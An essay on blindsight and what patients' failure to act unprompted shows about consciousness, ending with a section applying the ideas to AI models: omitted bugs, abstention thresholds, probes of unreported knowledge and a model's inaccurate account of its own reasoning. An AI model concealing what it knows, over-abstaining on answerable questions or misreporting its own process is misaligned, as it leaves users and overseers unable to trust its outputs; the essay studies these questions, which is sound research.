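People can also avoid situations in which they feel unsure. Carlebach and Yeung's *Subjective confidence acts as an internal cost-benefit factor when choosing between tasks* tested this in five experiments. On each trial, people chose one of two coloured circles and then judged which of two boxes contained more dots. The judgement was equally hard whichever circle they chose. The dots kept changing for half a second after the answer, and the choice of circle determined how strong the evidence was during that time.

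Because the extra evidence came after the answer, it could change how confident people felt but not whether they had been right. They more often chose the circle that led to higher confidence, even when the experimenters told them after every trial whether their answer was correct.

This may be the best model of how a patient could learn to neglect a blind field. Someone who seldom feels sure about things on the left might gradually stop relying on that side, even if their guesses about it are good. The feedback result suggests that telling patients they are usually right might not be enough to change the habit. But people in these experiments had to choose one of the circles and then answer, so they couldn't ignore both and do something else.

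Healthy people differ widely in how willing they are to commit. In an experiment by Rahnev and colleagues (2015), 22 people did a task that let them opt out. Two opted out on at least 396 of 400 trials, and two others did so at most five times. The researchers excluded all four. A patient who rarely acts on a faint impression might be like the people who nearly always opted out, but a general reluctance to commit couldn't explain why someone acts on impressions from one side and not the other.

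### An experiment with no question to answer

In all these experiments, people knew that they had something to judge. The results provide a little evidence on whether confidence improves prompted use and rather more on whether it affects commitment. The experiments don't test whether low confidence stops people from starting to act when they have no task. Stoerig's patients came closer to that situation because they had no cue, but she had told them to press a button for discs.

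In a direct test, healthy people could first learn that pressing a button earns a small sum when faint stripes are on a screen and loses the same sum when they are not. In a later session, they would listen to a recorded story while looking at flickering visual noise, in which the stripes would occasionally appear for half a second. The experimenter would say only that the session is about the story and that they may use the button if they like. Pressing it would be a new action, unlike TN's swerving, which adjusted a walk he had already begun.

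The noise is strong in some sessions and faint in others, and the stripes' contrast is changed to match. Koizumi's displays wouldn't work because they are matched so that people judge tilt equally well. High-contrast stripes are still easier to detect than low-contrast ones, and people would press for them more often for that reason alone. The experimenter should first adjust the stripes until people are equally good at saying which of two intervals contained them, and then check that people are less confident with the faint display.

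People should rate their confidence in a separate session, because *The Effect of Confidence Rating on a Primary Visual Task* found that giving these ratings can improve performance. They should also rate visibility, because Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2025) report in *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience* that confidence and subjective experience don't always change together. A surprise forced-choice test at the end, with the story still playing, would show whether accuracy had stayed equal while people were listening.

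Rare targets make the experiment slow. If stripes appeared in 1% of two-second periods, showing them 100 times would take about five and a half hours, and a sensible person with a d′ of 2 would press for only about 10 of them. At 5%, showing them 100 times would take 67 minutes, and the person would press for about 32, enough that low confidence could reduce the number. The experimenter would also have to count presses during blank periods, to distinguish responses to the stripes from a general urge to press.

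Changing the display might affect more than confidence, so another group should see an unchanged display after misleading feedback that their detection is poor. In *The role of confidence in regulating pre-decisional information search in sample-based decisions*, McCaughey used negatively distorted feedback to try to change people's general confidence. Magnetic pulses are less suitable. In *Action-Specific Disruption of Perceptual Confidence*, Fleming, Maniscalco and colleagues (2015) used them to reduce confidence in correct answers without changing accuracy, but they stimulated the premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements. If people then pressed less, the pulses might have disrupted the pressing directly.

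The table extends each account of blindsight to this experiment. These predictions, too, are inferences.

| Account | Faint display, equal accuracy | Discouraging feedback, same display |
|---|---|---|
| Low metacognitive trust | Fewer presses | Fewer presses, even if people see just as many targets |
| Weak conscious signal, strict response criterion | Fewer presses if people are also slower to say "yes" to the faint display | Fewer presses if the feedback makes people stricter |
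| Criterion not updated | Very few presses at first, more after practice with correct feedback | Little change, because the signals are the same |
| Strict perceptual criterion | Fewer presses if people experience fewer targets | Little change, because people act on what they experience |
| Separate unconscious signal | Presses only for targets that people consciously see | No presses for unseen targets, whatever people believe about their accuracy |

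An outdated criterion could make people respond to far fewer targets. Suppose that in the strong display, responses to blanks average 2 and responses to stripes average 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. The faint display halves all these numbers, so d′ is 2 in both displays and people score 92% in forced choice on either. Someone who presses whenever the response exceeds 4 will press for half the targets in the strong display. If they keep that cut-off in the faint one, they will press for about 3 targets in 100,000. If they lower it to 2, they will again press for half.

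The experiment would be less good at separating low trust from a strict response criterion, because demanding more evidence is one way of distrusting a signal. It would also test how confident people are, not how well their confidence tracks their accuracy, which was GY's clearer problem. *An investigation of how relative precision of target encoding influences metacognitive performance* (Kellij, Fahrenfort and colleagues, 2020) describes displays that might help test this. Its 35 students detected animals about equally well in scrambled pictures (69.3%) and during an attentional blink (70.0%), but their confidence better distinguished correct "no" answers from mistaken ones during the blink. However, an attentional blink only happens when people are busy looking for an earlier target, so it can't be produced in someone who has been given nothing to look for.

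## Whether missing spontaneous use shows missing consciousness

Many philosophers and scientists explain patients' inaction without mentioning confidence. They think patients rarely act on things in the blind field because they are not conscious of them. The argument has four steps:

1. People with blindsight do not use blind-field information unless someone prompts them.
2. When people are conscious of something that bears on what they want, they use the information without a prompt.
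3. So people with blindsight are not conscious of blind-field information.
4. So one function of consciousness is to make information available for actions that people start themselves.

The usual example is Marcel's thirsty patient, who ignores a glass of water in the blind field. The philosopher Robert Van Gulick agreed with Marcel in 1989 that information must normally be conscious to guide voluntary action. Owen Flanagan, another philosopher, used a water fountain as his example in 1992 and called this conclusion an inference to the best explanation. All three assumed that patients have no experience in the blind field, and used their inaction to work out what consciousness does.

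Lamme argued in the opposite direction, treating patients' inaction as a sign that blindsight is unconscious. If their inaction is our only reason for thinking they are unconscious of something, we can't also cite these patients as proof that acting requires consciousness.

Other versions concern what information the patient has, and are not directly about experience. Phillips quotes Tim Bayne, who wrote in 2013 that the lack of spontaneous use suggests the information is not accessible to the patient "at the personal level". On this view, the information belongs to a part of the patient's visual system and not to the patient. Fred Dretske argued in 2006 that patients lack information that could give them a reason to act, and connected this with their inability to act spontaneously on what they perceive.

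"Not conscious" in the third step could therefore mean that patients have no experience of the stimulus, that the information is not available to the person as a whole, or that it gives them no reason to act. One of these could be true of a patient when the others are not.

### Experience and access

Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, attributes the confusion to an ambiguity in the word "conscious". A mental state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as when someone feels pain or sees red. It is access-conscious if its content is available for reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. Block does not count a patient's forced guesses as rational control, and admits that he chose this definition to suit his argument.

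People usually have access to their experiences, but Block thinks an experience can occur without access. Someone deep in conversation may realise at noon that a pneumatic drill has been roaring outside for some time. Block says this person was hearing the drill all along, and so had the experience, but did not have access to it until noon.

If patients describe their blind fields correctly, they have neither experience nor access there. The lack of access is enough to explain why a thirsty patient doesn't reach for water in the blind field, because information that never reaches the systems for reasoning and deciding can't affect a decision. Guiding action is therefore a function of access, but it doesn't follow that it is also a function of experience. Block accuses Marcel, Van Gulick and Flanagan of making that inference.

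The slide from missing abilities to missing consciousness is easier to see in an argument about epilepsy. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield described patients who went on walking, driving or playing the piano during a seizure, but in a mechanical way. The philosopher John Searle took them to be totally unconscious, and concluded that consciousness makes behaviour more flexible and creative. But one of these patients threaded his way through a crowd, and Block asks why we should think he didn't see the people he avoided. Penfield described failures of planning and decision-making but mentioned no loss of sensation. Searle wrote elsewhere that a driver who was totally unconscious of the road would crash, which is hard to reconcile with an unconscious patient driving home.

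Block leaves open whether experience has a role in action. He calls it a "bold hypothesis, not a fallacy" that patients lack access because they lack experience. He compares three ways the brain might be organised. In the first, based on the work of the psychologist Daniel Schacter, information from specialised visual systems must pass through a system for experience before it reaches the "executive" system, which reasons and decides. In the second, a single system does both jobs. In the third, information reaches the executive system first and experience comes afterwards, with no effect on action.

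Under all three models, an injury that cut off the specialised visual systems would leave the patient reporting nothing and starting no actions from the blind field. We therefore can't tell from inaction which model is right, and only Schacter's clearly gives experience a role in guiding action.

Block also speculates that such a patient could still guess because a specialised system might influence the answer directly, without involving the executive system. He cites people with alexia, who can read only letter by letter but can often guess something about words they had no time to read. In one study they guessed better when they saw a word for a quarter of a second than when they saw it for two seconds, perhaps because the longer exposure gave the executive system time to try to read the word and override the direct route. If blindsight works the same way, a question could produce a good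 guess while the patient remained unable to start an action. Patients' slow, considered choices are some evidence against this idea.

### The superblindsighter

Block imagines a patient who learns to prompt himself to guess what is in his blind field. The thought that there is a horizontal line there just comes to him, much as some people just know what time it is. He can reason from this thought and act on it. But he says he only knows about the line, whereas he both knows about and sees an X in his sighted field. If we take his word for it, the information from his blind field is access-conscious without being phenomenally conscious.

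A "superblindsighter", someone who acted spontaneously on visual information without experiencing it, would refute the claim that only experience can make such information available for spontaneous action. Block wrote in 1995 that training had produced several cases that slightly resembled this, but that every lead he followed had failed. He considered the monkey Helen, who moved about freely after surgery on her visual cortex. But some of that cortex had survived, and she seemed to confuse brief tones with things she saw, so she may have had experiences of some kind.

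Block regards the apparent absence of superblindsighters as evidence of a close connection between experience and access. But blindsight always involves poor vision, as the neuropsychologist Martha Farah pointed out. This weakens Block's evidence, because poor visual information might itself prevent patients from becoming superblindsighters. Nobody has tested a patient who had normal visual information about a scene but no experience of it.

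The imagined patient also starts the guess himself and believes it, and real patients may fail to do these two things for different reasons. GY bet on his blind-field answers about as often as on his sighted-field ones, so he may already have believed his guesses to some extent. He may only have lacked the habit of asking himself what was there. An experimenter could try to teach that habit with regular reminders and then stop them. If the patient kept guessing and acting on the guesses, the problem would have been a missing habit rather than an inability to use the information.

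It would still be hard to show that such a patient had no experience. Phillips (2016), in *Consciousness and Criterion*, cites Dennett's suggestion that a superblindsighter who complained of missing experience might only be noticing, and misdescribing, how little information his vision gave him. Block can't settle the matter by trusting patients' reports, because he believes people can have experiences they don't know about. He has suggested that this may happen in extinction, a disorder in which people miss an object on one side when another object competes with it.

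To make GY's reports more dependable, Persaud and Lau had him read definitions of "qualia", the philosophers' term for the way experiences feel, taken from two reference works and from Dennett and Frank Jackson. GY then said he had qualia in his blind field only very rarely, on very easy trials with a very bright stimulus. Phillips objects that these definitions use examples such as the taste of a lemon or loud trumpets. A reader could easily conclude that only vivid experiences count, and so deny having qualia when his experience was very faint.

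### Does the same criterion govern reports and actions?

One of Phillips's three replies to the argument from inaction is that patients who apply a strict criterion to their reports probably apply one to their actions too.

Explaining the lack of unprompted action by a strict criterion assumes that people use the same criterion, or a similar one, for acting as for reporting. But GY was strict in one detection task and not in another, and monkeys without V1 leaned towards "yes". A criterion measured in one task therefore does not reliably predict the criterion in another, and reaching for a cup at home is not much like either of GY's tasks.

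Suppose a patient has a d′ of 2, reports a target only above a criterion of 2, but acts above a criterion of 1. They will report 16% of targets and act on 50%, so on about a third of targets they will act and then say that nothing was there. People around the patient would often notice this, but no one describes blindsight this way. So if patients have a single signal, their criterion for action must also be strict.

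But that conclusion relies on the same inaction that the strict criterion is supposed to explain. A better test would measure the criterion for action separately, by counting how often patients act when nothing is there. If a higher reward for finding targets lowered this patient's criterion for action from 2 to 1, they would act on 50% of targets instead of 16%, and on 2.3% of blanks instead of 0.1%. A patient with no usable information for starting actions would increase their responses to targets and blanks by the same amount.

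### Acting without a cue

Phillips also replies that some blindsight does not need a cue, citing Stoerig's patients. Their results barely weaken Flanagan's claim that patients never initiate activity towards the blind field, because the men were following a standing instruction to press when a disc appeared. TN had no such instruction, but his swerving may have been automatic.

Neither case shows unconscious information starting an action. Stoerig's patients may have been dimly conscious of the discs, as Phillips believes. The cases weaken the first step of the argument but do not settle whether spontaneous action requires experience.

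### Conscious but unused

The remaining reply is that people are conscious of many things they never act on. Phillips mentions the hum of a computer fan, distant traffic, shadows, and the specks that drift across the eye. If people are conscious of all of these, a lack of spontaneous action can't show by itself that someone is not conscious of something.

The examples show that spontaneous use is not necessary for consciousness. But a defender of the argument can make the weaker claim that conscious information is *available* for use whenever there is a reason to use it. A person who ignores the fan can still switch the computer off if the hum turns into a grinding noise. By contrast, Marcel's patient is supposed to have a good reason to act and still does nothing.

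This defence requires a stronger first step than the observation that patients don't use blind-field information. They must be unable to use it even when they have a reason to and the information is good enough. Marcel's example doesn't show this, since Phillips and Block both doubt that patients could recognise a glass in the blind field.

The strength of inaction as evidence also depends on what kind of consciousness we are trying to rule out. Suppose people with normal conscious sight act on 99% of the things they have reason to act on, and people who are unconscious of those things act on none. A single failure to act is then 100 times as likely from someone who is unconscious of the thing as from someone with normal sight.

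The comparison is very different if the alternative is dim conscious vision. A sensible person with such vision and a d′ of 2 might act on only 10% of rare targets. One failure to act is then about 1.1 times as likely in someone with no conscious vision as in someone with dim conscious vision, and ten failures in a row are about 2.9 times as likely. The ratio reaches almost 200 after about 50 failures in a row, but each must be an independent occasion on which the patient had both a reason to act and good enough information. Nobody has made such a count. Patients' inaction is therefore strong evidence that they don't have normal conscious sight in the blind field, but weak evidence that they have no conscious sight there at all.

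### Reasons for acting

Phillips answers Dretske by pointing out that a patient responds to a cue deliberately, not with a twitch of the hand. The patient understands the question and selects an interval or names a direction, and the blind-field information influences the choice. Phillips thinks this strongly suggests that the information gives the patient a reason for the choice, even if the patient would not normally mention it.

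But the information may explain a patient's answer without being the patient's reason for it. A patient who is "just guessing" may honestly say they answered "left" because they had to say something, which would also make sense if they had tossed a coin. A patient who knows that their guesses are usually right can reason that they guessed "left", so the target was probably on the left, but their premise is the guess, not anything they saw. Block makes the same distinction when he says that the information becomes available for reasoning only once the patient has heard and believed their own guess.

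Unless they are prompted to guess, patients have no guess to reason from when deciding whether to act. Prompting may therefore both lower their criterion and give them their only usable evidence about what is in the blind field.

### Whether distrust is a kind of unconsciousness

On some theories of consciousness, the explanation that patients lack consciousness and the explanation that they lack metacognitive trust describe the same failure. According to perceptual reality monitoring, a theory Lau helped to develop, the brain keeps checking whether activity in its visual areas reflects the outside world or is only noise or imagination. A person consciously sees something when the brain judges that the activity reflects the outside world. If the signals left after an injury to V1 fail this check, the patient will neither experience the stimulus nor treat it as real.

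On this theory, the trust that matters is automatic and differs from a person's considered opinion of their own eyesight. *Deflating inflation* gives two clear examples of confidence and visual experience occurring without each other. People can be sure what is in front of them with their eyes shut, and a student absorbed in Cartesian scepticism can doubt everything they see without losing their sight. These examples refute the idea that a person's confident judgements are part of seeing, but not the idea that an automatic check is.

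GY's bets point to the same distinction. On Lau's theory, he could have learned to rely on his guesses while the automatic check kept rejecting the signals. If so, encouraging a patient might increase unprompted action without increasing conscious experience.

Higher-order thought theories also make consciousness depend on something beyond the visual signal. As Phillips explains, David Rosenthal holds that a perception is conscious if the person has a thought about it. The two are separate, so the perception could survive without the thought. This makes unconscious perception easy to understand, but it doesn't explain why people with blindsight rarely act unprompted. For that, the theory would need an extra assumption, for example that people normally start an action because of the thought and not the perception.

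On first-order theories, consciousness depends on the visual processing itself, without any further check or thought. Lamme's theory, for example, requires signals to return to V1. Distrusting visual information and lacking visual consciousness are then separate problems. A patient could see dimly and disregard it, or see nothing and still trust their guesses, as a superblindsighter would. It would make sense to ask which problem keeps a particular patient from acting.

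Lau's group has looked for evidence in healthy people that such judgements affect experience. In one experiment, people tried to detect targets at the centre of gaze and further out, where vision is worse. The researchers raised the contrast of the outer targets until people were equally sensitive in both places. People were then more likely to report a target in the outer area, whether or not one was there, even when they were told after every trial whether they were right. In another experiment, people were worse at judging the tilt of a patch when other patches crowded around it, but more confident in their wrong answers.

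Lau's group concluded that people's experience of the edges of vision is "inflated", or richer than the signals behind it. *Deflating inflation* accepts the measurements but disputes the conclusion. A bias that survives feedback need not be visual, since superstitious people keep knocking on wood despite evidence that it doesn't work. High confidence may likewise change what people believe about their surroundings without changing what they see.

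In blindsight, a strict criterion and low confidence might be part of what it is to lack experience, in which case low confidence and absent consciousness are not rival explanations. They might instead cause the experience to fade, in which case a patient who regained confidence should also begin to consciously see more. Or they might affect only the patient's judgements, in which case that patient would act more but consciously see no more than before. Researchers can't decide between these possibilities by measuring confidence alone, because anyone who treats confidence as a measure of experience has already assumed an answer.

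### Too slow to guide movement?

Stephen Fleming and Matthias Michel also favour a perceptual reality monitoring theory. In *Sensory Horizons and the Functions of Conscious Vision*, they argue that conscious vision is too slow to guide movements as they happen. Their evidence is postdiction, in which a later stimulus changes how an earlier one seems to have looked. For example, two aligned lines can look misaligned if a rectangle appears 200 milliseconds after them. Fleming and Michel conclude that people do not generally see a stimulus consciously until about 350 milliseconds after it appears.

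If consciousness is too slow to guide quick movements, TN did not need conscious vision to swerve round the obstacles, and any link between consciousness and action must involve slower decisions, such as whether to fetch a drink. This fits the finding that patients rarely act unprompted on what is in their blind field. But even if consciousness is too slow for steering, it may not be necessary for slower decisions. Patients' guesses are also slow and deliberate, so if vision in the blind field is unconscious, some slow choices can use unconscious information.

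Phillips, in *Postdiction and the Speed of Consciousness*, proposes that people see things quickly but incompletely, and that later information revises the experience. He rejects the claim that consciousness is slow, and on his view a stimulus need not become conscious at any single moment. He supports this with experiments in which a second shape masked a target. When people answered quickly, they were much better at telling whether the target had been there than when they answered slowly, as if they had briefly had access to the information and then lost it.

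Fleming and Michel could say that unconscious vision guided the quick answers. Phillips replies that they can't assume this, because the evidence for unconscious control of movement is also in dispute. Much of it comes from a patient, DF, who could not judge the size of objects but opened her hand to the right width when she reached for them. The psychologist Thomas Schenk used mirrors to stop her from feeling the object at the end of each reach. Without that feedback, her grip was no more accurate than her judgements of size. She may have been using touch to correct her grip from one trial to the next, rather than relying on a separate unconscious system.

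If consciousness can be this brief, TN may have dimly seen each obstacle just long enough to step around it. We can't tell from the film of his walk, because he reported nothing and nobody stopped him halfway to ask.

### Who has to prove what

When the evidence fits both conscious and unconscious vision, it may matter which we assume. In *Scepticism about Unconscious Perception is the Default Hypothesis*, Phillips (2021) argues that we should start by assuming that a single conscious signal underlies everything people do with what they perceive. This assumption explains results from many kinds of task and is simpler than adding an unconscious signal, so anyone who believes in unconscious perception has to provide convincing evidence of it.

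Phillips adds that researchers have been too easily impressed by such evidence before. In 1983 Marcel, who later wrote about the glass of water, published well-known experiments on unconscious reading. He counted people as unaware if they scored below 60% on a test of awareness, where chance was 50%. Two years later, Jim Cheesman and Philip Merikle used a stricter test and could not reproduce his findings.

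Jacob Berger and Myrto Mylopoulos defended unconscious perception when discussing Peters and Lau's betting experiment, in which people tended to bet on the interval that contained stripes whenever they could judge the stripes' tilt. They suggested that people might perceive the stripes unconsciously and get a conscious but non-visual hunch that something had been there. Phillips finds this needlessly complicated. He also thinks the experiment provides no new evidence for his own side, because people may have used their bets simply to report which interval contained the stripes. Earlier research had found that people use the same signal to detect and identify such targets.

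Berger and Mylopoulos, in *Default Hypotheses in the Study of Perception*, reply that it is unclear what "default" means. It could mean the view most people accept, but vision textbooks routinely teach that unconscious perception exists. Ordinary opinion is harder to establish. In one survey, 90% of people said that an injured person absorbed in a film still had a pain but was not feeling it. Phillips objects that respondents could not answer that the person felt the pain but did not attend to it or forgot it. Berger and Mylopoulos think ordinary opinion matters little anyway.

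If "default" means the simplest view, they reply that theirs doesn't require two perceptual processes, because the same process could occur with or without consciousness, depending on what the rest of the brain does with it. They also doubt that any hypothesis should be assumed true until it is disproved, and point out that physicists took the Higgs boson seriously long before there was direct evidence of it.

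Phillips's account is still slightly simpler. Every theory needs a response criterion, but Berger and Mylopoulos also need a mechanism that makes perceptions conscious, and they have to appeal to hunches in some experiments. But simplicity should decide between the two views only if they explain the evidence equally well, and Phillips has to add criterion jitter of unknown size to explain GY's results with stationary targets.

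The two sides also disagree about what counts as perceiving. If patients guess above chance while denying awareness, Phillips attributes the denials to a strict criterion. If a stimulus affects people's behaviour but they guess at chance, he doubts that the *person* perceived it, because they couldn't use it to guide an intentional response. Berger and Mylopoulos object that such a demanding standard may turn the dispute into one about what the word "perception" means.

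Bayne's argument uses a similar standard but reaches a different conclusion. He seems to require that a person use information spontaneously before it belongs to them, whereas Phillips requires only a deliberate answer to a question. Patients with blindsight can give such answers but mostly don't use the information spontaneously, so their inaction can't show which requirement is right.

Berger and Mylopoulos want an experiment that avoids response bias and rules out hunches. If people then reported stimuli they had previously denied seeing, Berger and Mylopoulos would be more inclined to accept that perception is always conscious. The table applies the same approach to inaction. Several of the theories barely cover unprompted behaviour, so some entries are inferences.

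| Theory | Reading of inaction | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Experience makes information available for action | Patients have no experience of the stimulus, so they can't start an action from it | A superblindsighter who acts freely on blind-field information without experiencing it |
| Failure of access, with or without experience | The information doesn't reach the systems for reasoning and deciding | Patients who reason and plan with the information but still don't act on it |
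| Degraded conscious vision | Patients see dimly but apply a strict criterion to action | Patients who remain inactive after their measured criterion for action has become loose |
| Perceptual reality monitoring | An automatic check rejects the signals, so patients neither experience nor rely on them | Blind-field signals that pass the check without producing any experience |
| Higher-order thought, if such thoughts start actions | Patients have no thought about what they perceive | Normal spontaneous action from perceptions that people have no thoughts about |
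| First-order consciousness, with separate distrust | Patients don't rely on the signals, whether or not they experience them | Patients who come to trust their blind-field vision and still don't act on it |

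## What this means for reading the behaviour of AI systems

Suppose a user asks an AI system to summarise a computer program, and the summary leaves out a serious bug. When the user asks whether the program has a bug, the system finds it. Research on blindsight gives reasons not to conclude from this that the system was hiding the bug, or that it was unaware of it, because the same behaviour can arise in at least three ways.

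The system may not have had the information until the user asked. Once a question specifies what to look for, a language model can process the whole program again, whereas a patient guessing about a flash that has already gone can't look again. The system may also have registered the bug in a form it couldn't use when writing the summary. Or the information may have been available, but the evidence was too weak to meet a strict threshold for mentioning the bug.

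### Where a model's threshold comes from

Training, scoring rules and instructions can all change how readily a language model answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most tests reward guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and both errors and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular tests the paper examined gave no credit for "I don't know". A model trained to do well on such tests would have a lax criterion for answering, the opposite of GY's strict one.

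They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. If the probability of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only if p is greater than t. An error loses 3 points when t is 0.75 and 9 points when t is 0.9. Developers can also change the incentives during training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adjusting the reward for "I don't know" directly controlled the trade-off between accuracy and false answers.

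Models don't necessarily follow a threshold stated in the prompt. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models on 500 factual questions. With the threshold at 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point.

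At a threshold of 0.5, one of these models abstained on 483 of the 500 questions. When Moon's prompt ruled out abstaining, it got 32% of those 483 right. Abstaining on most of them was sensible, but across the 12 versions the models abstained on many questions they were likely to get right. Moon asked each model whether its own forced answer was correct, and used questions with known answers to convert its replies into probabilities. If the models had answered only when this probability exceeded 0.5, they would have answered 46% of the questions, with 71% accuracy. They actually answered 7%, with 82% accuracy. The conversion worked much less well when Moon calibrated it on one set of questions and applied it to another.

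Moon also trained a model to abstain according to the stated threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, it answered only 1% of questions, but over 90% when the prompt also asked it to keep its reply to a few words. Because an instruction about length removed almost all of the model's abstentions, they were poor evidence of what it could answer.

These results come from models far smaller than the leading ones. Moon reports that four frontier models tested by Kalai's group did abstain more as the threshold rose, although they still answered too often to benefit at the higher thresholds. All these experiments also asked the model a question, so they measure its threshold for answering, which may differ from its threshold for mentioning something nobody asked about.

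### A worked example: 90% when asked, 10% when not

In this invented example, a model must say which of two unrelated programs has a bug, when only one does. It is right on 90% of pairs. When a user asks it only to summarise a single program that has a bug, it warns of a bug 10% of the time.

A forced-choice score of 90% implies a d′ of about 1.8. If the model warns only when the evidence passes a fixed cut-off, a warning rate of 10% implies a c of about 2.2, a little stricter than GY's criterion in his yes-no task.

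But the same two percentages could arise without a strict criterion. The model's instructions might discourage unrequested comments, so it comments on bugs in only 12% of summaries, using an unbiased criterion when it does. Or the summaries might draw on no information about bugs, and the model might add a stock warning to one in ten of them, whatever the program contains. The table shows measurements that would distinguish these explanations, assuming each program produces the same internal response in both tasks.

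| Measurement | Strict threshold | Rule against unrequested comments | No information about bugs reaches the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings about programs with a bug | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Warnings about programs without a bug | 0.1% | 2% | 10% |
| Correct forced choices about bugs it had warned of | Almost 100% | 96% | 90% |
| Warnings when the bugs are more obvious (d′ = 3.5) | 66% | 12% | 10% |

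Programs without bugs are the equivalent of blank trials. A typical test with 500 of them would produce at most one false warning if the system uses a strict threshold, about 11 if it follows a rule against comments, and about 50 if it gives stock warnings.

An experimenter could also offer the model a reward for warnings, as with patients. If this lowered a strict threshold to the unbiased point, the model would warn about 82% of programs with a bug and 18% of those without, whereas stock warnings would rise equally for both. But a prompt that offers a reward for finding bugs also tells the model to look for them, so a better score might come from a new search rather than a lower threshold. Making the bugs more obvious avoids this problem because the request stays the same.

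The model should also rate its confidence after each forced choice. If its confidence is no higher for the correct 90% than for the mistaken 10%, a confidence threshold can't pick out the warnings worth giving.

Behaviour alone can't settle everything in the last column of the table. The model may never have worked out whether there was a bug, or it may have worked this out in a form that didn't influence the summary. To tell these apart, researchers have to look inside the model while it writes the summary, before anyone asks about bugs.

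### Answers a model ranks first but never gives

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measured how much factual information models contain beyond what their outputs express. The researchers had three open models produce 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 short-answer questions, such as who wrote a book. They then paired correct answers with incorrect ones and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which a scoring method ranked the correct answer higher.

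Some scoring methods used only the model's output probabilities, including the probability that it would produce an answer and the probability that it would call a proposed answer true. The researchers also trained a simple classifier, or probe, on the model's internal activity to predict whether an answer was correct. On average, the probe scored 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best output-based method. The gap ranged from 14% for one model to 57% for another.

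On 7.2% of questions, a model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, but when the researchers supplied that answer, the probe ranked it above every incorrect one. For example, when asked who makes the Volvo B58, a model gave a probability of 76% to BMW, which makes an engine called the B58, and almost none to the correct answer, "Volvo Buses". The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first.

A strict threshold for answering can't explain these cases, because the model answered 1,000 times and was wrong every time. Gekhman and colleagues compare them to a word on the tip of one's tongue and don't mention blindsight. The comparison with forced choice is still useful, because in both cases the experimenter supplies the correct answer as an option. Even without the probe, the models were better at judging proposed answers than at producing them. Good performance on multiple-choice questions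 may therefore greatly overstate what a model could produce without being given options.

A successful probe also doesn't show that the rest of the model can use the information. The researchers trained the probe on other questions whose answers they knew, and it may have learned to combine signals that the model never combines.

### Information that is ready for report

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The paper describes a way to find information that a model is ready to put into words. The researchers calculated how small changes in a model's internal activity alter the chance that it will produce a particular word, immediately or later. They averaged this effect over 1,000 texts to measure a general readiness to use the word rather than its role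 in one sentence. They call the resulting set of representations the J-space.

The J-space can contain things that the model doesn't write. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 fabricated search results, words such as "fake" and "fraud" were active there, though they didn't necessarily appear in the reply. This is a closer example than the abstention experiments of information that a system has available but doesn't report unprompted.

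Other information affects what the model writes without entering the J-space. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, give the example of line length. Models keep count of the characters in a line, which helps them predict when the line will end. The count is normally absent from the J-space but appears there when a task requires it. A question can therefore make information newly available, so a correct answer is weak evidence about what the model could have volunteered.

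The researchers also replaced the concept "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model was processing a Spanish passage. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and it gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello. But it still continued the passage in Spanish. The model used separate information to write and to answer questions, much as TN may have steered using information he couldn't report.

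In the worked example, researchers could apply these methods to the summaries that don't mention a bug. If "bug" is active in the J-space during many of them, the information was available and something else stopped the warning. If only a probe can find it, the information was probably present but not ready to be reported. If neither method finds it, the model may not have checked for bugs at all. That conclusion would be tentative, because Gurnee and colleagues describe their method as approximate and incomplete, and its basic form covers only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary.

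A model might also have one threshold for information to enter the J-space and another for mentioning it, as Michel and Lau propose for perceiving and responding in people. Dehaene and Naccache suggested presenting images at graded contrasts to see whether J-space activity switches on suddenly while earlier layers respond gradually. Later analyses by Gurnee's group partly support this pattern. Early layers represented both readings of ambiguous evidence, but the J-space quickly settled on one.

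### Whether a model's confidence guides its answers

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Kumaran and colleagues used a design very close to the comparison of forced-choice and yes-no answers in GY. Models first had to choose one of four answers, so the researchers could measure their confidence before abstaining was possible. The models then saw the same questions with an option to abstain. In a third phase the researchers altered the models' internal activity, and in a fourth the researchers stated a confidence threshold.

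According to Moon's summary, confidence predicted abstention, and altering one model's activity showed that confidence also caused it. But GPT-4o, a large model, abstained on 47% of questions when told to answer if it was more than 10% confident. A random choice among four answers is right 25% of the time, so a model that followed this instruction should almost never have abstained.

In *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, Phua (2025) set out to build blindsight into simple artificial agents. The agents moved around a small grid, classified a degraded cue and sometimes gave their confidence. Confidence above 0.5 counted as a bet, which won a point if the answer was right and lost one if it was wrong. Lower confidence counted as no bet. After training, Phua removed the self-model, a component that summarised the agent's internal state.

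Across 20 trained agents, average accuracy was 88.5% with the self-model and 88.2% without it. The probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen error was 92% with the self-model and 50%, the level expected by chance, without it. Phua calls this synthetic blindsight.

The result depends heavily on how Phua connected the parts. The agent's confidence depended only on the self-model, and its choices did not use it, so removing the self-model was bound to affect confidence but not accuracy. Without it, confidence stayed at about 0.54, just above the cut-off for betting, so these agents would have bet on nearly every answer, which would have been profitable at 88% accuracy. They could no longer tell their correct answers from their errors, but they were not cautious. This makes them a better model of GY's bets than of patients' failure to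 act unprompted, though an imperfect one, because GY's bets tracked his accuracy to some extent.

A model that is asked why it didn't mention something may give a wrong explanation. Dehaene and Naccache cite earlier work by Anthropic researchers in which a model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it had reached the answer.

### Self-monitoring as an indicator of consciousness

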